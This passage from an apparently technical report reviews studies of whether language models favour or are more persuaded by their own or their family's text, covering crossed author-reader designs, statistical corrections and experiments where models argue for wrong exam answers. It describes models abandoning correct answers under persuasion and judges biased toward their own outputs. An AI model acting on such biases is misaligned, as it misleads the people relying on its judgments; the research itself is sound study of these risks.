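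The control can also reverse a conclusion about how to reduce the bias. Chen's team found that letting judges reason before their verdict lowered the harmful rate, but the results were mixed with Roytburg's control. For example, Qwen2.5 14B's remaining bias on maths was −2.8 points when it answered immediately and +18.4 when it reasoned first.

Two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, which may explain why GPT-4 seemed biased against its own news summaries. On one of the two news collections, its votes for other models' inferior summaries were 17.8 points higher than for its own. But those other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. For summaries and other tasks without an answer key, the team also had to let models decide which answer was worse, so the weaknesses of a panel apply here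 too.

One of the team's checks comes close to a persuasion experiment. They kept only the other models' responses that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that just the reasoning differed. Averaged over the three subjects, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own response by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. Most of the other eight judges slightly favoured the other model's response. The check didn't test whether reasoning could change a judge's answer, because both responses argued for the answer the judge had already given.

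### Items from a shared pool

The texts in all of these studies differed in wording. Having another model rewrite them, which a later section covers, reduces this difference. Chae's team avoided it by having models choose from fixed sentences instead of writing their own. Each of ten models picked 20 story elements from the shared list thirty times, giving 300 sets. All ten then scored every set three times on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story was worth telling. The models saw no indication of which model had chosen a set.

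Seven of the ten judges scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. The gaps ran from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6 35B. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores, so Kimi may simply choose well. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a separate term for each source of variation:

score = overall average + *b* × (1 if the set is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge's leniency + chooser's skill + a term for the particular set

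*b* is the self-preference that remains after accounting for the other terms. It was +0.18 points with all ten judges. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Without those two judges, *b* was +0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06.

A judge that gives almost everything the same score can appear to prefer its own sets when it doesn't. If its sets are weak, scoring them like everyone else's gives them higher scores than the other judges' scores predict. In a persuasion study, a reader that changes its answer for nearly any argument could create the same false self-preference, which is one more reason to drop such readers after a pilot.

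The conclusion depends partly on excluding those two judges, so the team also fitted a version that kept all ten and let *b* vary by judge. The average was again +0.18, but the interval, from −0.08 to +0.44, now included zero. The standard deviation across judges was 0.41, more than twice the average. The experiment therefore doesn't show a self-preference common to all judges, though a particular judge may still favour or disfavour its own choices.

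For a follow-up experiment on labels, the team paired each judge's own sets with other models' sets that the same judge had scored almost equally without labels. This works for measuring the effect of a label, but not for testing whether a judge favours its own sets when they are unlabelled. A judge that overrates its own sets by half a point would have them paired with sets that are really half a point better, which would hide the bias. For that test, the matching scores must come from someone other than the judge.

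A fixed pool can also be used for arguments. The experimenter writes 40 one-sentence reasons to choose the expensive supplier, and each author picks five. If the purchasing agent still switches more often for its own model's picks, the cause is the choice of reasons, because the wording of each reason is fixed. Giving both authors the same five reasons to write up, as suggested earlier, tests wording and arrangement instead.

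### Equal quality without an answer key

The choice between the two suppliers has no answer key, and two paragraphs can both be accurate while one is far more convincing. Chen and colleagues point out that judging a persuasive essay includes verifying its factual claims and its logic. An experimenter can still check those by giving both authors the same fact sheet and discarding any paragraph that invents a delivery time or contradicts itself. These checks don't measure how persuasive a paragraph is, and asking judges to rate that would let their tastes influence the result again.

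The most useful definition for a persuasion study is that two arguments are equally good if they move readers unrelated to either author by the same amount. Those readers see the same paragraphs under the same conditions as the purchasing agent, and the experimenter subtracts their gap from the agent's:

premium = (agent's switching rate for its own model's text − its rate for the other text) − (outside readers' rate for the first text − their rate for the second)

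If the agent switches in 30% and 24% of trials, and readers from three other developers switch in 27% and 23%, the premium is 6 − 4 = 2 points. This method uses all the paragraphs instead of only matched pairs, so it avoids the matching errors described above. If the readers' baseline rates differ greatly, it is safer to do the same subtraction in log-odds.

The outside readers must not include the model that wrote the other text. Suppose models A and B write one paragraph each, and each reads both paragraphs. A's paragraph has strength *p* for a neutral reader and B's has strength *q*. A adds *a* to the strength of its own paragraph, and B adds *b* to its own. The gap between A's paragraph and B's is then *p* + *a* − *q* for reader A and *p* − *q* − *b* for reader B. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves *a* + *b*, and more data from these two readers can't separate *a* from *b*.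 Models closely related to A or B cause a milder version of the same problem.

On this definition, part of a premium can be a sensible response. The agent's own model may mention delivery times because it shares the agent's main doubt about the cheaper supplier, while outside readers care more about returns. Its paragraph is then better for the agent than for them, and the difference counts towards the premium even though the agent has responded to a relevant reason. This is the right way to count when measuring how strongly copies influence each other. To find out whether the agent judges its own model's arguments badly, the experimenter also needs to use questions with known answers and check whether the extra persuasion leads the agent to more wrong answers.

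## Separating a taste for one's own text from a taste for all model text

An experimenter with several models can have each one write paragraphs and read all the paragraphs, so that each model serves as an outside reader for the others. This crossed design needs no separate panel of outside readers. Its results fill a square table with a row for each author and a column for each reader. An own-model premium can appear only on the diagonal, where a model reads its own text.

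### How the table separates the effects

The additive model treats each cell of the table as a sum, much as Chae and colleagues did with their judges' scores:

cell = overall mean + author effect + reader effect + premium (only where author and reader are the same model)

The author effect is how much more persuasive a model's text is than the average author's, for all readers alike. The reader effect is how much more readily a model switches than the average reader, whoever wrote the text. Suppose three models write paragraphs for the expensive supplier, and the cells give the percentage of trials in which each reader switches to it:

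| Author | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 20 |

For all three readers, A's paragraphs are the strongest and C's the weakest. This makes reader A seem to favour its own text by 15 points, since it switches in 60% of trials for its own paragraphs and in 45%, on average, for the other two authors'. It also makes reader C seem to disfavour its own text by 15 points, since it switches in 20% of trials for its own paragraphs and in 35% for the others'. Comparing readers on the same text doesn't solve the problem, because some readers are easier to persuade than others. Reader A is the easiest, and that is the only reason it responds to A's paragraphs 15 points more often than B and C do.

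The off-diagonal cells give the switch rate to expect on the diagonal if no model favours its own text. Reader A switches 10 points more often than reader B for C's text, and B switches in 50% of trials for A's text, so A should switch in 60% of trials for its own text, which it does. This prediction needs at least three models, so two models alone can't show which of them favours itself.

In a full square table, the average premium is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of all the others, here 40 − 40 = 0. Each author and each reader makes up the same share of the diagonal cells as of the other cells, so strong authors and easily moved readers raise both means equally. If each model were 6 points more persuaded by its own text, the diagonal cells would be 66, 46 and 26, and the difference would be 6.

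The shortcut fails when a cell is missing. If the result for author A and reader B is missing, the other five off-diagonal cells average 38, and the subtraction gives a false premium of 2. Fitting the model by least squares, which finds the values that best fit the available cells, still gives 0.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in crisis, contains a real case like reader A. Three models scored the replies of 25 models. One of the three, Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to favour its own family's replies strongly, but it gave nearly every model high scores. After adjusting for this leniency, its scores for its own family were 0.009 lower than the additive model predicts, which is less than the typical cell's error of 0.016.

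The additive model also assumes that a strong paragraph is stronger by the same amount for every reader, and this assumption can fail. Suppose A's paragraphs beat the average by 15 points for reader A, which tells good arguments from bad ones sharply, by 10 for reader B, and by 5 for reader C, which hardly does. Suppose C's paragraphs fall short by the same amount for each reader, and B's are average. If every reader switches in 50% of trials for an average paragraph, the diagonal is 65, 50 and 45, and its mean is 5 points above the mean of the other cells. No model favours its own text in this example. The gap appears because the best author is also the most discerning reader, which is a likely combination among language models.

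In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving each judge its own sensitivity to quality:

judge's score = judge's leniency + judge's sensitivity × human score + own-model term + family term

Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and each other's answers, and three trained annotators also scored every answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. But the annotators often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). As with matching on noisy scores, noise in the human scores raises the own-model term for strong authors and lowers it for weak ones, which could explain part of the difference between Claude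 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. A persuasion study can use the same equation with the outside readers' switching rate in place of the human score.

In the invented table, the premium is exactly 0 in percentage points but −0.04 in log-odds, so a premium that appears in only one of the two units is probably an artefact of the scale.

### Models prefer model-written descriptions

The best-known crossed experiment closely resembles the purchasing agent's task. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions. They wrote product descriptions from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's text, abstracts from the paper's full text without its abstract, and plot summaries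 from the film's title and year alone. Each model then saw a human and a model description of the same item, in both orders, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

Research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. They saw only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model-written text:

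| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito's team defines AI–AI bias as the amount by which models choose model-written text more often than people do. The gap is large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

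In a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were not told who wrote the texts, so they may have responded to style and not to the author's identity. He also suggested that human descriptions, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers put a lot of work into their abstracts. They argued that if the models were responding to better writing, people should have preferred it too. They accepted that style may be the cause, through a halo effect in which a familiar style makes the product itself look better.

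The reply is convincing for products, where the 53-point gap for GPT-4's text is too large to be explained by the tastes of six assistants. The gaps of 11 and 17 points for papers could change with six different assistants. Models' taste for model text also varies by task. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models chose between literary passages written by people and by models, and without labels they chose the model's passage about half the time.

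### Whether each model prefers its own

Laurito's team did not test whether a model prefers its own descriptions to those of other models, but the public data allowed that test. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used item counts from 21,828 valid trials to rebuild the three tables, each with five author models and five reader models, and fitted the additive model. Each cell is the share of valid trials in which the reader chose the model's text over the human's.

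| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Premium (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to +5.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to +2.7 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to +12.1 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to +4.6 | 0.14 |

The pooled premium is 1.9 percentage points, and its interval includes zero. In 4 of the 15 combinations of author and item type, the model that wrote the text preferred it more strongly than any other model did, and 3 would be expected by chance. Every model chose the model-written product descriptions 26 to 59 points more often than people did. Nearly all of the preference for those descriptions is therefore shared by the five models.

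The p-values come from a permutation test. If a model's identity makes no difference beyond the author and reader effects, it shouldn't matter which reader counts as "own" for which author. Five readers can be matched to five authors in 120 ways. Żatuchin computed the premium for all of them and counted how many were at least as large as the real one. For products, 29 of the 120 were, which gives a p-value of 0.24.

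With 6 points added to the diagonal of the invented table, the correct matching gives a premium of 6. Of the other five matchings, three give 0 and two give −3. The correct matching gives the largest premium of the six, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. A three-model study cannot get a lower p from this test, however large the premium. The lowest possible p is 1/24 (0.04) with four models and 1/120 (0.008) with five.

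Żatuchin also ran a regression on the individual trials, the analysis many researchers would try first, and got a very different answer. The pooled premium was 0.135 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.034, almost four standard errors from zero, which would normally count as strong evidence. The regression accounted for correlation between trials about the same item, but it still treated thousands of trials as separate evidence about the premium when there were only 75 cells, 15 of them on the diagonal. Any quirk in how one reader responds to one author repeats in all of that cell's trials, so running more trials only measures the quirk more precisely.

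The film cells varied 7.4 times as much as chance in the individual trials would produce, the product cells 3.7 times and the paper cells 1.1 times. Some of this variation appeared even when the same cell was rerun. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run, 66% in a second and 70% in a third, while its unusable answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142. The cell is therefore the right unit of analysis, and adding models improves a study more than adding trials, as the worked study later in the report shows.

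The design would have detected a 5-point premium 97% of the time, but it would often have missed one below 3.4 points. These data are compatible with a 2-point effect, like the one left in the purchasing agent's example after subtracting the outside readers' gap.

The age of the models also limits the result. None of the five was released after 2024, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023 or earlier. Żatuchin also declares that he runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share one taste or each prefer their own text affects that business, but this is a smaller worry because anyone can recompute his numbers from the public counts.

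### What the order of the texts does

Laurito's team showed every pair in both orders, but a reader's habit of choosing the first text can still make a strong preference look mild. Suppose a reader takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% chooses the model's text nine times out of ten. Averaged over both orders, it chooses the model's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time.

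In the runs with recorded positions, presentation order decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, order decided 72% of items, compared with 26% in Żatuchin's comparison cells. This pulled Llama's share for its own text down to 63% and made it seem to disfavour itself by 19.5 points. Among items where the choice was the same in both orders, Llama's share for its own text was 83% and the difference was +1.9 points. Mixtral's apparent preference for its own text shrank in the same way, from +12.1 points to +0.2. Averaged over the four comparisons Żatuchin could make, order affected own and other text about equally, so it probably didn't hide a preference for own text in the tables as a whole, though it would have badly misled anyone studying Llama alone.

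Awuni and colleagues offer a simple check for whether a judge is following position or is merely undecided. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, its choice changes between the two orders with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's choice changed for 78.8% of pairs, which can't result from indecision but can result from picking the first answer about 88% of the time. They counted such reversals as ties, which also makes any real preference look smaller. Among pairs with a consistent choice, the family effect was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, but this isn't a corrected estimate because some judges contribute far more of these pairs than others.

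### When a model's own text repeats its belief

One older table of the same shape does show a premium. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave a model a factual question with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. They kept questions where the passages led to different answers and only one was correct. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as author and reader. Their score is

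score = (answers from the model's passage − answers from Wikipedia) / (answers from either)

On questions where only Wikipedia was right, the score averaged 0.595 when readers saw their own passages and 0.447 when they saw another model's. That means they took the answer from their own passage about 80% of the time and from another model's about 72% of the time, a premium of about 7 points. Żatuchin's test gives this premium a p-value of 1/24, the smallest possible with four models.

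Żatuchin doubts that this is a preference for the model's own text, because a passage by the reader's own model also states what the reader already believes. Product descriptions avoid this problem, since every author works from the same features. Tan's team had tested a version of the prior-belief explanation by asking GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B each question without any passage, and keeping only the questions where that answer differed from the answers in both passages. Applying the diagonal subtraction to these two models gives a premium of 0.13 before the filter and 0.115 after it. On a second set of questions, the premium is 0.11 both before and after. So agreement with the reader's unaided answer explains little of the premium.

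That doesn't rule out the belief explanation, because a model may partly believe an answer that it doesn't give when asked once. The cells also use different sets of questions, because Tan and colleagues selected a set for each pair of author and reader, partly based on how that reader had answered. The additive model can't fully remove differences between these sets.

Laurito's film summaries may have the same problem. The models wrote them from a title and a year, so each summary depended on what the model had learned about the film, and a copy would have learned much the same. Żatuchin's estimate of the premium was also largest for films.

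### Human text is the wrong comparison

A model's strong preference for its own text over human text is very weak evidence that it prefers its own text to another model's. The clearest example is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), which took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before chatbots were common and had models rewrite the opening summary from the rest of the CV. A model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same candidate. Bias is the rate at which the model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the other, so a bias of 82% means it chose its own 91 times out of 100.

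After controls for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own summaries over human ones. The biases were much smaller when the alternative was another model's summary, and not all of them favored the model's own text. DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 15.5% toward its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's and 12% over GPT-4o's, which means it chose its own 58 and 56 times out of 100. Llama showed little bias, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

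The uncorrected choices show an author effect, since both DeepSeek and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek chose its own about 64% of the time, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's about 70% of the time. The comparison with Llama is less clear, because DeepSeek chose its own summaries over Llama's about 84% of the time, while Llama chose DeepSeek's about 53% of the time. DeepSeek may be favouring itself, or Llama may barely distinguish between two machine-written summaries, since it was also close to 50% when it compared its own with GPT-4o's.

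The estimates also depended on how the models wrote the text. When the models polished the existing summary instead of writing a new one, DeepSeek's bias rose to about 23% against GPT-4o and fell to 8.5% against Llama. Measured against human raters' choices, Llama's bias towards its own text over GPT-4o's was 12.9%, but the interval, from −22% to +47%, was too wide to show whether Llama favoured its own text.

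### One model or a whole family

If a model is more persuaded by its own arguments, the effect may be limited to its own text or extend to text from its whole model family. If it extends to the family, a message from a smaller sibling would persuade the model almost as well as one from a copy of itself.

Awuni's team measured the family version in pairwise choices, where every judge gives out the same total support. This removes the reader effect, so they could compare judges on the same text. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Answers from Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families had a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading because it includes the author effect. That comparison gave Qwen a bias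 of 16 points and Yi −0.4, because Qwen wrote the best answers in the panel and Yi wrote the worst. In persuasion, some readers switch far more than others, so the experimenter has to remove both effects.

The ranks in the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues also have no reader effect, so the average bias of 1.22 positions is an own-model premium as the additive model defines it. Because the bias was measured in models released in 2026, it is the best reason to doubt that Żatuchin's result holds for current models, although Ansari's judges ranked eight long answers for quality, whereas Laurito's models chose between two items based on short descriptions.

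Much of that premium appears to extend to the model's whole family, however. Ansari's team found that the two judges from a family together ranked the family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. They say this can't separate a model's preference for its own answers from its preference for its family's, because the family average includes the model's judgments of its own answers. But if both averages give every answer equal weight, solving them together shows that a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other companies did, and its sibling ranked those same answers about 1.2 positions higher. Being the same model rather than a sibling would then add only about 0.2 positions.

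The older tables are less informative. In Tan's data, Żatuchin found that siblings' passages had almost as much extra influence as the reader's own (0.163 against 0.203, both compared with passages from another company's models). In Laurito's data, the only siblings were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than the additive model predicts, a difference well within chance. One pair of siblings can't settle the question, so a crossed study of persuasion should include at least two models from each of several developers and fit a family term as well as an own-model term.

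## Unlabelled arguments by the same model and by others

Most crossed experiments record which of two texts a model prefers. Nikeghbal and colleagues recorded how often a model gives up a correct answer, which is closer to what the purchasing agent does when it drops a supplier.

### Arguments written to order

The experiment uses two separate conversations. In one, a model sees a four-option exam question and has to defend one of the wrong options. It must write exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, start by stating that this option is correct, attack all the other options and avoid hedges such as "however" and "although". If it can't do this, it prints a fixed refusal marker. In the other conversation, after answering the question correctly, the reader sees this argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice.

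Seven models both wrote and read arguments: GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 26B, two Llamas and three sizes of Qwen3.5. The 2,052 questions covered all 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and each model argued for every wrong option. Running every combination would have taken about 1.7 million model calls, so the models read each other's arguments only in the ten-sentence version with no stated author.

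In the older experiment with Wikipedia passages, a model's own passage often stated the answer the model would have given without it. Having models argue for wrong answers avoids this problem, because a copy of the reader then has to argue against the answer its own weights produce. The copy may still pick the reasons most likely to persuade the reader, but it can't do so by repeating the reader's answer.

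The table gives the share of correct answers each reader abandoned. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, based on resampling the questions.

| Reader | Gap (own − other, points) | Other models' arguments | Own model's arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +10.2 ± 2.8 | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | +5.8 ± 2.4 | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | +2.6 ± 2.4 | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +2.1 ± 2.1 | 13.6% | 15.7% |
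| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.2 ± 1.1 | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −3.0 ± 2.9 | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.0 ± 2.2 | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| Mean | +1.6 | 48.6% | 50.2% |

Four readers changed their answers more often in response to arguments from their own model, and three did so more often in response to arguments from other models. Nikeghbal's team concludes that other models' arguments are not systematically more persuasive than a model's own.

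### The premium in these flip rates

The paper doesn't estimate an own-model premium, but its table allows a rough calculation. Every model is both an author and a reader, so under the additive model the average premium is the difference between the two means, or +1.6 points. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the standard error is 5.2/√7, or about 2.0. With only seven readers, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors each way, from −3 to +6 points. The interval is probably too wide, because part of the spread comes from differences in how well the models argue, which cancel out in the average. It still includes a premium of 6 points, as large as the purchasing agent's original gap, and a small effect in the other direction.

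The estimate of +1.6 points is also not very stable, because it depends on Llama 3.1 8B. This model wrote the weakest arguments, which moved the other readers only 24% of the time, while those readers gave in to other models' arguments 40% of the time on average. A less easily swayed reader would have resisted arguments that weak, but Llama 3.1 8B still abandoned 97% of its correct answers when it read them. Its poor writing therefore lowers the average for other models' text but hardly lowers the average for a model's own. Without this model as author and reader, the means are 42.5% for own arguments and 43.4% for others, and the premium becomes −1 point.

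The 24% conflicts with the paper's statement that a reader's flip rate varied by at most 10 points between authors. If that statement is right, the premium without the small Llama would be between about 0.6 and 2.3 points. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, the premium for all seven models is −0.05. The sign of the estimate therefore depends on one reader and on the choice of unit.

Refusals add another uncertainty. GPT-5.1 refused to write 0.1% of the arguments and Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3%, and an author's flip rate counts only the questions for which it wrote an argument. Readers abandoned 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes, so if authors refuse more in some subjects than in others, part of the gap between two authors' flip rates comes from the questions.

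### GPT-5.1's strength as an author

GPT-5.1 abandoned 21.3% of its correct answers after reading its own model's arguments and 15.5% after reading other models' arguments, a gap of 5.8 points. GPT-5.1's arguments were also more persuasive to the six other models, which had no part in writing them. They persuaded those models at least 57% of the time on average, while the other authors' arguments did so about 53.5% of the time. Under the additive model, this difference in strength accounts for at least 3.5 points of the gap, leaving at most 2.3 points as a premium for its own arguments.

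GPT-5.1 rarely changes its answer, so a better argument may gain fewer points with it than with an average reader. If so, GPT-5.1's strength as an author explains less than 3.5 points. Checking this requires data on how GPT-5.1 responded to each of the other strong authors, which the paper's overall averages don't provide.

The averages also exaggerate the link between writing persuasively and being hard to persuade. Nikeghbal and colleagues report that the most stable readers were also the most persuasive authors, but each author's score excludes its own model as a reader, so GPT-5.1's score leaves out one of the hardest readers to move and the small Llama's leaves out the easiest. If all seven models argued equally well, GPT-5.1 would still score about 54% and the small Llama about 40%. That accounts for 14 points of the gap between their scores, which is at least 33 points.

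The team also measured how much of the variance in flip rates came from the reader, the author and the subject, using only the cells where author and reader differ. The reader accounted for 76.7%, the author for 12.0% and the subject for 9.3%, leaving about 2% for everything else, including any special response of one model to another. Such responses could still be large enough to matter. The readers' average rates have a standard deviation of 32 points, and if that corresponds to 76.7% of the variance, the remaining 2% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points.

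### Disagreements that arise without instruction

Agents in a working system usually disagree because they reached different answers, and each argues for its own. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, studied this kind of disagreement with seven open-weight models. The models judged whether comments were sarcastic and whether statements were positive or negative, and answered yes-or-no commonsense questions. Each model labelled every item ten times, with a short explanation each time. The reader then saw its own label and explanation next to the opposite label and explanation from another agent, and chose again.

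The influence score adds up how far the reader moves towards each label when the other agent argues for it. Suppose that, on its own, a reader calls a comment sarcastic in 7 of 10 tries. After an argument for "sarcastic", it calls the comment sarcastic all 10 times, a shift of 0.3. After an argument for "literal", it chooses "literal" 9 times instead of 3, a shift of 0.6. The score is 0.9 out of a possible 1. A separate backfire score measures shifts away from the argued label.

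The largest model from each of the four developers read explanations by all four models. Averaged over whichever items were available, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was less influenced by other models than by itself. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.14 on sarcasm, from 0.57 to 0.42 on commonsense and from 0.79 to 0.65 on sentiment. Llama 3.3 70B was influenced 13% to 27% more by other models than by its own copies.

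These averages cover different items. A model can disagree with a copy of itself only on items where its ten tries produced both labels, which were 2.1% of the sarcasm items for Gemma 3 27B and 58.1% for gpt-oss-20b. The scores for arguments by other models also include many items that the reader labelled the same way all ten times. On those items, the test can only use arguments against that label.

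Laustsen and colleagues also publish the scores for each type of item, which allows a closer comparison. The table uses only items on which both reader and author had given both labels. Each cell shows the influence of the reader's own model, then the average influence of the other three.

| Reader | Sarcasm | Commonsense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
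| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.76 |

The diagonal subtraction gives a premium of +0.10 on sarcasm, −0.02 on commonsense and −0.05 on sentiment, or about +0.01 overall. The sarcasm premium falls to zero without gpt-oss-20b. Even with that model included, 4 of the 24 ways of matching readers to authors give a premium at least as large as the real one (p = 0.17). Some scores also rest on few instances, such as the 30 for Llama reading Gemma on commonsense.

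Llama's preference for other models' explanations is an author effect. In every task, Llama's explanations influenced each of the other three readers less than any rival's did, and, as would be expected, they also had little influence on Llama. They averaged 7 words, against 23 for gpt-oss-20b, and often just restated the label. On sarcasm, Qwen responded so badly to them that its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.53 when the researchers removed both agents' explanations but kept the labels.

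The response of gpt-oss-20b to sarcasm is harder to attribute to differences in author strength. Gemma's explanations moved Llama more than gpt-oss-20b's did (0.72 against 0.61) and moved Qwen about equally, so Gemma was no weaker as an author. Yet Gemma's explanations moved gpt-oss-20b by only 0.21, while its own model's explanations moved it by 0.67. The backfire scores for gpt-oss-20b follow the same pattern, at −0.02 for its own explanations and −0.27 to −0.44 for the others'.

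Laustsen's team ran one more test of this on sarcasm, with gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. They swapped the two label-and-explanation pairs in the prompt, so that each model saw its own pair as the other agent's and vice versa. The influence on gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and the influence on Llama fell from 0.58 to 0.43. So both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, whichever agent it was attributed to. Since Llama also favoured gpt-oss-20b's explanations, the result suggests that they were better, or at least longer. The team did not repeat the swap with Gemma, which would have been a more useful test.

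In these data, gpt-oss-20b on sarcasm is the best candidate for a real own-model premium, but it is one model on one task. Sarcasm is also the task where the text gives the least evidence, and gpt-oss-20b couldn't settle on a label by itself for 58% of the items.

The paper also pairs a large and a small model from each of three families. Each pair gives only the average of the two models' premiums. For the Gemma and Qwen pairs, on the same kind of items, that average ranges from −0.12 to +0.11 across the three tasks, with a mean of about +0.02. On average, these models were influenced about as much by the other model in their family as by a copy of themselves.

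### Two matrices from 2025

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) had nine small models try to persuade each other about 1,500 tweets on the war in Ukraine. Each model played 18 invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian AI researcher living in Germany. One model wrote an argument for or against a tweet, and another answered five versions of the question of whether the tweet was true, before and after reading the argument. Roy measured the change in answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the answers stay the same. This measure doesn't show the direction of the change, so a reader that moves away from the argument can score as high as one that moves toward it.

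Roy reports that Mistral Nemo and Phi-3 mini, which both scored 0.25 for their own arguments, are highly receptive to reasoning in their own style. But both models respond strongly to every author's arguments. Phi-3's score was between 0.25 and 0.26 for all nine authors, and its own arguments moved it slightly less than the other authors' arguments did on average. Mistral's scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.25.

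The results for the Qwen models are hard to trust. For example, the scores for the 1.8B model persuading the 4B model match those for the 4B persuading the 1.8B to six decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Among the five other models, the average score is 0.154 when a model reads its own arguments and 0.151 when it reads another model's. This difference of about 0.004 is much smaller than the gap between the least and most persuadable readers, which score 0.04 and 0.25.

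The other matrix comes from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which seven models tried to persuade each other on MMLU questions and 1,000 debatable claims. Three of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, so the matrix has ten rows and columns. The team compares whole rows and columns and doesn't single out the cells where a model persuades itself. As in the other experiments, the reader mattered more than the author. Reasoning lowered the rate at which readers accepted a wrong answer by 3.4 points, or by 10.4 when the author's reasoning was also visible. Nikeghbal's team switched reasoning off, so agents that reason before answering may change their answers less often than the table of flip rates suggests.

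One of Zhao's side experiments happens to compare arguments a model receives directly from a model with the same weights with arguments relayed by a different model. Hunyuan 7B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, argued with its reasoning mode on and persuaded the same model with reasoning off in 63.9% of cases. When Llama 3 8B read the argument and then made the case to Hunyuan in Llama's own words, the rate was 65.5%. Zhao's team suggests that Llama's style may suit the final reader better than the original author's did, which would be surprising because the original author and the final reader have the same weights. The 1.6-point difference may be noise, but there is no sign that Hunyuan was easier to persuade in its own words.

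Zhao and colleagues also found that adding length makes an argument more persuasive, even when the added text is meaningless. Hunyuan's arguments persuaded Qwen2.5 7B 46.3% of the time without Hunyuan's reasoning attached and 65.8% with it. When meaningless padding of the same length replaced the reasoning, the rate was 62.3%. It was 47.0% with 20 padding tokens (words or parts of words) and 67.8% with 1,000.

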